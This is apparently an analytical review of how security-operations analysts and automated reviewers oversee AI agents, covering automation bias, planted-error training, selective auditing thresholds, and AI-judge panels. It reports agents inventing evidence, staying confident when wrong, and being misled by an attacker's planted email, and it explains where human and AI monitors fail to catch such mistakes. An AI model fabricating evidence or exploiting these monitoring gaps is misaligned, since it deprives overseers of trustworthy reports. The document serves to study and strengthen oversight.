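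Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but infers from the high approval rate that many users click by reflex. The inference is plausible, but it rests mostly on the experiment, because an approval rate can't show how careful users are unless we also know how many requests they should have refused.

The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. They may well read plans more carefully, since a plan is longer, comes up less often and determines what happens next. But users can also reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, and they rarely have such preferences about routine actions like listing the files in a folder.

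The approval rate also leaves out permission requests that people have switched off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and about half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules are sensible, but others allow almost anything, so a dangerous command could run without being counted in the approval rate.

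An approval rate is most useful to a SOC as a reason to look further. If one analyst approves 99.9% of an agent's verdicts and a colleague with the same kind of cases approves 94%, at least one of them is probably making a lot of mistakes. The SOC would have to reinvestigate some of the cases to find out who.

### Analysts with an AI assistant

Studies of security analysts are more directly relevant, but they have mostly measured things other than how often analysts catch automated mistakes. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 requests that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly asked it to explain commands and other technical records, or to help word a message. SecurityBrief UK quoted one of the researchers as saying that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious.

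This is encouraging, because the analysts seem to have used the model as a reference and made the decisions themselves. But they were volunteers, and they were using a model from 2023 that had no access to the SOC's own systems, so it couldn't have searched the clerk's mailbox. An agent today investigates the alert first and presents a verdict whether or not the analyst wanted one, which makes it much more tempting to agree.

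Singh and colleagues described what analysts asked GPT-4 but did not evaluate its answers, so their study can't show how often the model misread a command or how often an analyst noticed. According to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, the Australian research agency plans to follow up with two years of data and the analysts' own accounts of their experience. Those accounts might reveal some of the errors that analysts caught, but not the ones they missed.

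The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to investigate two simulated alerts, either with Dropzone AI's agent or without AI. One alert concerned access to stored files and the other a series of failed logins. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025), the group without AI used standard tools from Amazon and Microsoft. People with the agent finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other, and their accuracy was 22% and 29% higher. Their reports stayed as detailed throughout the study, while the other group's became 27% less detailed.

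Dropzone AI supported the project and belongs to the Alliance, which says the company had no influence on the content. Random assignment makes the result more credible than a customer survey, and a good agent quite likely helps analysts with alerts like these. But the trial measured how good the final answers were, not how well people catch an agent's mistakes.

Suppose analysts working alone get 70 of 100 cases right, and an agent gets 90 right. Analysts who always copy the agent would also get 90 right. Their accuracy would rise by 20 points and they would save a great deal of time, but they would catch none of the agent's mistakes. If they instead checked its work and corrected half of its ten mistakes without changing any correct verdicts, they would get 95 right. In either case, most of the improvement would come from the agent, so average accuracy is a very limited measure of how well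 people catch its mistakes. The trial also used only two alerts, which gave the agent few chances to be wrong.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a language model alone often left out critical details or got facts wrong. Summaries that analysts and the model produced together could be more readable and consistent, and took the analysts less effort. These findings are less informative about whether an analyst who receives a finished summary on a night shift would notice what is missing.

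No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a SOC agent's finished investigations and counted how many of the errors professional analysts caught. More broadly, Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for handling alerts and found that only a few had tested their systems in real operations.

### From the laboratory to the night shift

Findings from students and game players may not apply to experienced analysts, who know their network, can run another search, and can ask a colleague. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment in which knowledge of the particular network improved accuracy more than general expertise did. An analyst who remembers that the company closed its Warsaw server last year will catch the mistake at once, even when tired.

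Expertise alone is a less reassuring safeguard against missed mistakes. The radiologists were experts, and *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also failed to detect fake identity documents when the fakes were rare. The SOC employees whom Moosmann and colleagues tested were usually right, but they judged alarms directly, without an agent's verdict to rely on.

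Tools for checking a verdict help only if the analyst already doubts it. The analyst can open the mailbox record in a few seconds, but has no reason to if the verdict is convincing. A second reviewer helps more if the two look at different evidence. Two reviewers who each independently caught 60% of mistakes would together catch 84%. If both read the same summary and believe the same old note, the second will catch almost nothing that the first missed. A second independent reviewer would also nearly double the number of mistaken objections, from about 50 to 97 in the example.

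Laboratory experiments can also overstate how well people catch mistakes. Most of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the participants usually knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody told the analyst in the Manchester SOC to watch for outdated notes. The general patterns probably carry over to real work, since rarity affected radiologists in their own clinic, but the percentages probably don't. The programming testers' 13.6% and the radiologists' 70% shouldn't be used to predict what share of an agent's errors a SOC analyst will catch.

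A SOC could measure its own catch rate the way the hospital did. Evans and colleagues inserted test cases under fictitious names, and none of the radiologists reported noticing one. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on a test case, the system identified it as a test, which prevented follow-up tests for invented patients. A SOC could likewise add wrong verdicts to the queue and reveal them only when an analyst objects. Fifty of them over nine months would give an estimate accurate to within about 13 percentage points. That wouldn't distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 70%, but it would easily distinguish either from the 0% of an analyst who approves everything.

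## Whether training helps people catch more mistakes

Training is a common response when a SOC plants wrong verdicts to measure its catch rate and scores poorly. How much it helps depends on the type of training. The evidence, which comes mostly from simulated control rooms, airport X-ray screening and psychology laboratories, is more encouraging about practice on realistic mistakes than about explaining why people miss them.

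### Warning people or letting the machine fail

The simplest training is a warning that the machine can be wrong. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the machine failing. Twenty-four engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. The students learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session and trained with the aid on another day. All of them were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly throughout training for half the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten faults for the other half, who also got feedback from the experimenter on which faults they had detected.

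In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. This is a very large difference, even with only about a dozen people in each group. When the aid again raised no alarm three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the warned students had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training.

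The training did little to help students catch another kind of mistake, the wrong diagnosis. On the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Experience had made them more suspicious when the aid raised no alarm, but not when it gave a diagnosis. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched no more closely when there was no alarm.

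Both kinds of failure occur in a SOC. An agent that closes an alert without showing it to anyone is like the silent aid, while one that tells a reviewer the Warsaw login came through a company server is like the aid with the wrong diagnosis. A course that covered only the first kind could leave analysts just as likely to trust a fluent verdict. The experiment also doesn't show how long the lesson lasts, because the students took the test on the day they trained.

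Some researchers are more pessimistic. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, about software that advises doctors on prescriptions, says that remedies such as exposure to failures, training about the bias and prompts to verify have had little success. But a SOC doesn't need to prevent the bias entirely. If a course raised the share of mistakes caught from 40% to 55%, it would probably be worth the money.

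### Practice when mistakes are common

Rarity is one of the main reasons people miss things, so an obvious remedy is to make mistakes common for a while. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested in 2007, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one increased the number of rare targets people found. For that remedy, the experimenters inserted a burst of cases into a long search that had rare targets and no feedback. Half the cases in the burst contained a target, and people learned immediately whether they were right. False alarms also rose, so people may partly have become more willing to say they saw something.

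Practice with many targets seems to help professionals, at least briefly. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners searched three sets of bags with few banned objects, then a set with many, then another with few. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Nobody has shown that the benefit would last half a day, let alone a week, so the result supports a warm-up before each shift more than an annual course. An analyst could start the day by reviewing 20 finished investigations, ten of them wrong, and see the answer after each.

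In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tried scattering the extra targets through the work instead. Their 102 students looked for a T among Ls, and one in ten ordinary screens contained a T. Fifty extra screens helped about equally whether they came in a burst or one at a time, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with 32 students, scattered targets raised the share of rare targets found from 68% to 76%. False alarms may not have risen because a T is fairly easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. Evidence in a SOC is more ambiguous, so reviewers who became more suspicious would probably also object more often to sound verdicts.

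In another experiment, 160 students searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment suggested why. Planted targets made people look first at whatever resembled those targets, but didn't make them inspect more of the screen before giving up. An analyst drilled on spotting outdated notes may therefore become very good at it and still overlook a search that covered too few days.

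How trainers give feedback also matters. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more inclined to say nothing was there, and this shift was significantly larger in experiments that gave feedback after every case. If an agent is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who gets feedback on every verdict will be told 49 times in 50 that there was nothing to find. A SOC would do better to give immediate feedback only on planted mistakes. Weekly totals might be harmless, but the evidence on summaries comes from one publication.

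### Planted threats at airports

Airports have gone furthest in planting test targets in everyday work. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the fake threat removed. The system records every hit and miss.

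Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The airport planted a threat in 2.9% of images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them this way. Their scores on the planted threats predicted how well they did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Scores on planted cases can therefore indicate how well people perform on real ones, but no security certifier has yet shown this for an exam on AI agents.

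The scores need a lot of data. Reliability here means the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in ability and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided that the threats were hard enough for screeners to miss more than a tenth of them. Multiplying the number of planted cases by k changes the reliability from r₁ to r₂:

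r₂ = k × r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

By this formula, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 170 planted cases, and reaching 0.9 takes about 390. The researchers consider 0.7 good enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested.

If the same held in a SOC, an analyst reviewing 240 verdicts a shift, 2.9% of them planted, would reach 100 planted cases in about 14 shifts. At 60 verdicts a shift, it would take about 57 shifts. After three months, a manager could reasonably use such a score to decide who needs coaching, but not who loses a bonus.

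This study shows that planted threats measure performance, but not whether they improve it, because it had no comparison group working without them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a 2016 study, reports that inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. A second reviewer would double the checking work, though, while planting errors at the airport's rate adds only about 3% to the queue. A SOC that can't add a second reviewer may still find planted errors worthwhile.

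### How a SOC could plant mistakes

A SOC that plants mistakes in case files needs to make them look natural. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 professional screeners on images from their own airport. About one planted threat in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the other items in the tray. Badly aligned threats were easier to spot, although without them the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. A clumsy edit to an agent's report could reveal the mistake in the same way, and the reviewer would learn to look for clumsy edits.

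A safer method is to let the agent make the mistake itself. An engineer takes an old alert whose answer the SOC knows, changes its names and dates, alters what a copy of the agent can see, and lets the copy write its own verdict. Applied to the Manchester case, the exercise could produce several kinds of mistake:

| Planted mistake | What the engineer does | What a careful reviewer would find |
|---|---|---|
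| Outdated information | Leaves the old note about the Warsaw server in the agent's memory | The company closed the server last year |
| Search too narrow | Limits the agent to two days of login records | The intruder first logged in nine days ago |
| Attacker's instruction | Adds an email describing the login as a planned test | Nobody in the company ordered a test |
| Invented evidence | Adds a web address that no search returned | The address appears nowhere in the logs |
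| Excessive response | Lets the agent propose disabling the account on the day before payday | Ending the sessions and resetting the password would be enough |

The fourth is the exception because an engineer may have to write the invented address into the report by hand. The variety matters because practice on one kind of mistake seems to do little to help people catch other kinds.

A planted case must have supporting records in the systems that analysts search. Otherwise, only analysts careful enough to check the mailbox will find that the user doesn't exist and realize the case is fictional. The SOC should also block any action the case proposes, and reveal the exercise before a reviewer phones the payroll clerk.

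The SOC would record the share of planted mistakes each reviewer catches and the share of sound verdicts they reject. Reviewers should give a reason for each objection, since someone who rejects the Warsaw verdict because the agent "seems too confident" has caught that mistake by luck. If a reviewer approves a planted mistake, a message should immediately show which record would have revealed it.

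### Security training for ordinary staff

Security departments already give other employees similar training by sending them simulated phishing emails and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In a 2025 study of about 19,500 hospital staff, this kind of training had only a small effect.

There are good reasons to expect more from SOC analysts. Spotting attacks is part of their job, while for a nurse reading email between patients it is a distraction. Analysts also have tools for checking a suspicion and enough knowledge to understand a correction, whereas a nurse may have to guess whether an unfamiliar address belongs to a supplier.

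The comparison still gives some reason to doubt that training helps, because the study observed people in daily work, where they were busy and most messages were harmless. A reviewer with a long queue of mostly correct verdicts is in much the same position. If analysts were shown a training page after approving a bad verdict, with 50 more verdicts waiting, they might well close it as quickly as anyone else.

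### Checklists and better questions

A SOC could tell reviewers exactly what to check instead of training them to be more careful. The spacecraft experiment gives this some support. On the nine faults that the aid handled correctly, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the readings needed to verify its answers, while those who later accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at 49%. A checklist for login alerts might require the reviewer to open the phone confirmations, the mailbox rules and the source of any claim about company servers.

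Two analysts who follow the same list will at least open the same records, so their work should become more consistent, but both will miss anything the list leaves out. Different methods can still lead to the same answer. In the Florida fieldwork described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, analysts with the same type of alert reached the same conclusion, although some looked up every outside address first and others began by identifying the computer involved.

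A reviewer can open the right record and still not use it. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. Becker and colleagues also recount experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of a screen they had not yet examined. People searched no more thoroughly and missed just as many rare targets. Analysts in a SOC could easily click through a checklist without checking the evidence carefully.

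Changing the question may work better. In one experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, people who had to pick the item most like the target, rather than say whether a target was present, no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But the problem returned when other researchers added a second question asking whether the chosen item was a target. A SOC could ask reviewers to name the weakest piece of evidence behind each verdict. In the Manchester case, that might lead them to the old note. They would still have to decide whether a doubtful note justified reopening the case, and the rarity of mistakes would again make them less likely to do so.

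No published study seems to have compared a checklist with a course for people who review agents. A checklist is easier to revise, and new staff can use it on their first day. A course is more useful for mistakes that nobody has thought to list.

### Learning on the job

Experience, a long form of training, helps people catch more of an AI system's mistakes, but even very experienced people can still miss more than half of them. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated only 20% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 46%. When it was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.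 The rarity of wrong suggestions can't explain these results, since they made up nearly a third of the last 40.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* gives the best account of how security analysts learn to work with an agent. Two doctoral researchers worked as tier 1 analysts at a large university's SOC in Florida for 14 months and built an agent they called the Companion. It searched the SOC's records, looked up outside addresses and drafted a report, but could not change any system. For the last four months, other experienced analysts could use it if they wished. The researchers studied 108 alerts that six analysts had handled with it, but three of those analysts handled 100 of the alerts.

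At first, analysts used the Companion for only three alerts in four weeks, because it described its search results in words that they felt they had to check. After the researchers made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, use climbed to nearly half of all the SOC's alerts in the last four weeks tracked. Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions to match how they liked to investigate and report. With an analyst's own instructions, the typical final report matched 98% of the Companion's draft, compared with 70% under the original instructions. The researchers concluded that the more analysts shaped the Companion, the more comfortable they became trusting it.

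That trust may have been justified, but the study did not test whether it was. Nobody planted errors, and no independent analyst reinvestigated the cases. The reuse figure is also a poor measure of justified trust. When the researchers changed the report's layout but not the Companion's reasoning or searches, typical reuse was 94%. Analysts apparently kept more of a draft when it looked the way they wanted, even if the investigation was no better. They also chose which alerts to give the Companion, and may have picked the easy ones.

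Some of what the analysts did is reassuring. They kept the Companion's text in 91% of cases but its verdict in only 67%, so they were not just accepting everything it wrote. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and found that the Companion had made it up. Another closed an alert as harmless after the Companion had mistaken an example of malware in the alert's reference notes for something found on the computer.

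In nearly all the disagreements, however, the analyst judged an alert benign when the Companion had not. In the seven cases where their verdicts directly conflicted, the Companion had called the activity malicious and the analyst called it benign. Of the 40 alerts on which the Companion was uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those may all have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But a wrong dismissal, like the one based on the old Warsaw note, would be among those 38, and nothing in the study suggests that anyone would have found it.

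Screenshots would not necessarily have helped. A screenshot of a real search result proves that the Companion did not invent the result, which is valuable, but it shows nothing about searches the Companion never ran. A screenshot of the old note would prove only that the note existed.

The researchers think their observations ease the worry about analysts trusting AI too much. They add that the Companion was unofficial and that analysts used it at their own risk, which probably made them careful. They also offered it only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, all with at least six months there, so that users would be less likely to miss its errors. A company that required new recruits to use such a tool could not count on the same caution.

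The three main users reported saving time. The researchers put the savings at 30–50%, though that figure relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work used to take. One analyst said they used the time to examine alerts in more depth. If that is typical, a good agent might improve review even without training, by giving people more time to think.

### A trial that would settle it

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have trained SOC analysts to review an agent's work and then measured whether they caught more of its mistakes. *The extended hollowed mind*, which is about AI and learning in general, proposes two measures that such a trial could use: how often people correct planted errors, and how much time and effort they put into checking.

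It would need at least four groups, each spending two hours on its preparation:

| Group | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Comparison | A course on an unrelated security subject |
| Warning | A talk on automation bias and how agents fail |
| Practice | Finished investigations, half of them wrong, with the answer after each |
| Checklist | Instruction in a fixed review procedure, which the group then uses at work |

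Starting a week later, every analyst would work ten ordinary shifts with 60 verdicts each and ten with 200, in random order. One verdict in every hundred would contain a planted mistake, or 26 in each analyst's 2,600 verdicts. A third of the planted mistakes would be of a kind that nobody had practised. Analysts would know that the trial included planted mistakes but not how many, and would get no feedback on them, because feedback would also train them. Investigators would recheck a random sample of the other verdicts to estimate how often the agent itself had been wrong.

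The trial would have to be large. If the usual catch rate is 40%, and individual analysts' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 60 analysts per group would give at least an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 55%, even from the quieter shifts alone. The four groups would need 240 analysts in total, the whole staff of about 24 typical SOCs. Colleagues who sit together would also compare notes, so it would be better to assign whole SOCs to each group, which would take even more analysts. A certifier or a large agent vendor could organise a trial of this size, but an ordinary employer could not.

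All groups would repeat the 20 shifts six months later. Until then, half of the practice group would get a few planted mistakes each week and be told the answers. Comparing the two halves would show whether people need these reminders, but with 30 analysts in each half, it would reliably detect only a difference of about 16 points or more.

Mistaken objections to sound verdicts would matter as much as catches. Suppose that practice raised the catch rate from 40% to 55% but also doubled the share of sound verdicts that analysts rejected, from 2% to 4%. Over the 20 shifts, each analyst would catch about four more mistakes and raise about 51 more mistaken objections, or about 13 for every additional catch. At ten minutes each, those objections would take a little over two hours for every additional mistake caught.

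If the practice group did better than the comparison group on both kinds of shift, and still did better after six months, the results would provide the evidence now missing for the training view. If it did better on shifts with 60 verdicts but not on shifts with 200, supporters of the limits view would be right about volume, and a manager would have to shorten the queue before paying for the course. If analysts improved only on the mistakes they had practised, a SOC would need to update its exercises each time its agent began making a new kind of mistake.

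## Whether selective review can replace review of every action

If practice helps reviewers only when the queue is short, a SOC has to decide which verdicts and actions to leave unreviewed. Reviewing everything can also cause missed attacks. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) simulated a system that sent its alarms to an analyst who was assumed to be 90% accurate. When the analyst had time for only 12% of the alarms, the system acted on 97.1% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 12.6%. When the analyst reviewed every alarm, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but the system acted on only 88.5% of attacks because the analyst wrongly dismissed some real ones. Those dismissals follow directly from the assumed 90% accuracy, but real reviewers make such mistakes too.

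SOCs can reduce human review by limiting what the agent may do, approving reversible actions automatically, escalating only risky cases, reviewing a random sample of actions, or having a second AI check the first. Most would combine several of these.

### Permission limits and automatic approval

Reviewers don't need to check actions that an agent cannot take. The Companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* could not change any system, so the only harm from a run that went wrong was a wasted investigation.

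Tight limits also make an agent less useful. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, observes that organisations often restrict an agent until it fits a traditional risk assessment, which mostly confines it to narrow, procedural tasks. In the Manchester case, a read-only agent would find the forwarding rule at 18:34, but the intruder would keep receiving invoices until an analyst acted.

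Permissions also do little about wrong conclusions. To dismiss the Warsaw login because of an old note, the agent needs permission only to search records and close an alert. The SOC could stop it from closing alerts, but then people would have to close all 4,500 a day.

For actions that do change systems, Reid and colleagues suggest letting automated rules handle the low-risk, reversible ones. People would still review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, and any in which the agent has low confidence. Ending the payroll clerk's sessions is a good candidate for automatic approval, since an innocent clerk can log in again.

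Reversing an action on a computer doesn't always undo the harm to the business. An analyst can re-enable a payroll clerk's account in seconds, but employees will still be paid late if the lockout has already made payroll miss payday. Someone also has to notice that the action was wrong. And if a SOC judges each action separately, an agent could isolate 300 hospital computers without review because each isolation is reversible. The SOC could prevent this by requiring approval after, say, the fifth computer in an hour.

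### Escalating the risky cases

Several large AI companies have moved towards using risk to decide which actions a person reviews, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required users to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has argued that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

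A SOC can list high-impact actions in advance, but uncertainty is harder to judge. If the SOC relies on the agent's own confidence to decide what to review, it will miss the agent's confident mistakes. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had three AI models estimate whether agents built on them would complete 100 programming tasks. When the agent failed, 62% of the estimates had put its chance of success at 70% or more. If a company had escalated only the tasks with estimates below 70%, most of the failures would not have been reviewed. Asking the model to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced the share of these confident failures from 72% to 45%.

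The models are about a year old and the tasks were hard, so the percentages may not apply to a SOC agent today. But the Manchester agent could easily make the same kind of mistake, because the old note gives it no obvious reason to report low confidence.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, offer a partial remedy. A reviewer reads every decision whose confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share, γ, of the rest. The organisation chooses α, the share of all the AI's mistakes that it will allow to escape review. Each mistake the reviewer finds then moves the threshold:

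- A mistake found in a spot check raises it by η × (1 − γ − α) / γ.
- A mistake found below the threshold lowers it by η × α.

The step size, η, sets how quickly the threshold moves. With α at 20% and γ at 5%, a mistake found in a spot check raises the threshold 75 times as far as a mistake below the threshold lowers it. The difference is large because a 5% spot check finds only about one in 20 confident mistakes, so each one it finds represents many that nobody read.

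Gibbs and colleagues proved that the share of mistakes escaping review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) / n, where n is the expected number of mistakes so far. This holds even if the confidence scores are useless, although the reviewer may then have to read far more. The guarantee is strong for an AI that is often wrong, but an agent that makes 4.5 mistakes a day would take 44 days to make 200, and even then the 1/γ term alone would allow a difference of ten percentage points. The proof also assumes that the reviewer recognises every mistake. If reviewers always believe the old note, it will never cause the threshold to rise.

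### What a random sample can show

A random sample is as likely to include a mistake the agent made with high confidence as one it made with low confidence. Some security companies already use sampling. Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of the alerts the company's AI processes. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* describes checking 20 of about 500 alerts a day, using a sampling level based on the assumption that the work is already good.

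Suppose that an agent gives 4,500 verdicts a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, so it makes 4.5 mistakes a day. A reviewer who checks a 5% sample sees 225 verdicts a day and, on average, one mistake every 4.4 days. If the reviewer notices half of the mistakes in the sample, the SOC catches one about every nine days, while the agent makes about 40 mistakes in the same period.

| Share sampled | Verdicts a day | Hours a day at 10 minutes each | A mistake is in the sample every | The reviewer catches one every | Time to reach 3,000 verdicts |
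|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45 | 7.5 | 22 days | 44 days | 67 days |
| 5% | 225 | 37.5 | 4.4 days | 9 days | 13 days |
| 10% | 450 | 75 | 2.2 days | 4.4 days | 7 days |
| 20% | 900 | 150 | 1.1 days | 2.2 days | 3.3 days |

As a way of catching mistakes, this is hopeless. It is much better as a way of measuring the agent. If a share p of verdicts is wrong, the chance that n random verdicts contain no mistake is:

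(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent gets 0.1% of its verdicts wrong, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. A SOC that finds no mistakes in a sample of that size can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, provided the reviewer would have noticed every mistake. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the SOC can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.2%, and it would need to review about 6,000 verdicts without finding a mistake to establish 0.1%. Skimming 3,000 verdicts at two minutes each takes 100 hours, but the reviewer is unlikely to notice every mistake. Investigating them properly, at ten minutes each, takes 500 hours.

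An agent can also have a low overall error rate and still miss every real attack. In the large SOC where only one alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack, an agent that dismissed every alert would be wrong 0.01% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 of its verdicts would have a 74% chance of containing no mistakes. A SOC therefore needs to measure separately how often the agent misses attacks, which it can do by planting test attacks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of a security agent, the agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or about 3%, and raised false alarms on 85 of 319 harmless cases. These results make an error rate of one in 1,000 look optimistic.

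Even an accurate measurement doesn't prevent a particular harmful act. If the agent wrongly disables the payroll account at 18:36, there is a 95% chance that the sample will miss it, and a reviewer who draws the case the next morning is too late to prevent it. To stop 80% of an agent's mistakes by random review alone, a SOC would have to read 80% of the agent's actions before they took effect and recognise every mistake among them. The measurement also goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or somebody adds a note to the agent's memory.

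### A second AI as the reviewer

A second AI can read all 4,500 verdicts without getting tired. PwC estimates that SOCs usually sample about 10% of closed tickets, and it sells an agent that reviews every one. The best evidence for this approach is that Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A wrongly dismissed alert is harder to catch because it contains no dangerous command.

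*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI review with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack, 225 of them attack-related. Having the model review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

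They then built a system that divides the work among three AIs. The first investigates an alert and proposes a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first AI's private reasoning, and the third acts as judge, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. This system missed 3.1% of the attack-related alerts, while the simpler methods missed at least 40.4%. The judge overturned 31 verdicts, all correctly.

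All 31 were false alarms, and the judge caught no missed attacks, so the result is weaker support for a second AI than it first appears. On a smaller set of 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 92.6% of attack-related alerts, the same as the full system. Most of the improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to have come from a better first investigation. The test was also rather easy in one respect, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated everything from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack-related alerts.

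In a second recorded attack, the system missed one alert. The investigator searched for a web address that occurred only once, found only the original alert, and proposed to dismiss it. The challenger and the judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed.

Using models from different companies to check each other helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would by chance. If two models are each wrong in eight cases out of 100, both would be wrong in fewer than one of the 100 by chance. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about five, so the second model could catch only about three of the first one's eight mistakes.

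Adding more models may not solve this. Kohli (2026) found in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, and that the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models' mistakes overlapped much less with those of smaller open models. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so as reviewers they would raise many mistaken objections.

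None of these judges reviewed security investigations, where giving the reviewer different evidence may matter more than using a different model. A second AI with access to the company's current server list could catch the Warsaw mistake even if it ran on the same model as the first. If it saw only the first agent's report, it would probably accept the note.

### Adjusting review to the reviewer's load

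Most escalation rules send the same cases to a human reviewer however busy that person is. Conklin and colleagues propose changing the rules as the reviewer gets busier. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who operates the combat systems while also watching a security display that covers nearly a thousand devices.

Software would estimate the sailor's load from data the submarine already records, without attaching sensors to anyone. Load would count as high if there were more than 15 vessels or other objects to track, or three manoeuvres in an hour. The software would separately estimate how exposed the submarine is to cyberattack, for example because a communications link is open. High load would raise the threshold for showing the sailor minor alerts, and high exposure would lower it.

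For each case, the system would then choose one of four depths of review:

| Depth of review | What happens | How it might work in the Manchester case |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic handling | The AI deals with the case and keeps a record | The agent closes the alert unread |
| Spot check | A person checks the single riskiest step | An analyst reads the four refusals and the acceptance on the clerk's phone |
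| Full audit | A person checks the whole chain of reasoning | An analyst follows every search to the verdict |
| Outside help | Specialists elsewhere take the case | The SOC passes it to an outside investigator |

Conklin and colleagues recognise that a sailor who sees fewer cases may start to approve them without thinking. They therefore require the system to keep every automatically handled case for later audit and to make people review some of those cases periodically. These reviews would keep the sailor in practice and could uncover confident mistakes that the escalation rule missed.

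This design has no performance results yet. Conklin and colleagues describe its main assumption, that a person's surroundings predict how well they review, as a hypothesis that testing could disprove. A SOC could try something similar with the number of open incidents and the number of analysts on shift, but it would have to check whether catch rates fall when many incidents are open and few analysts are working.

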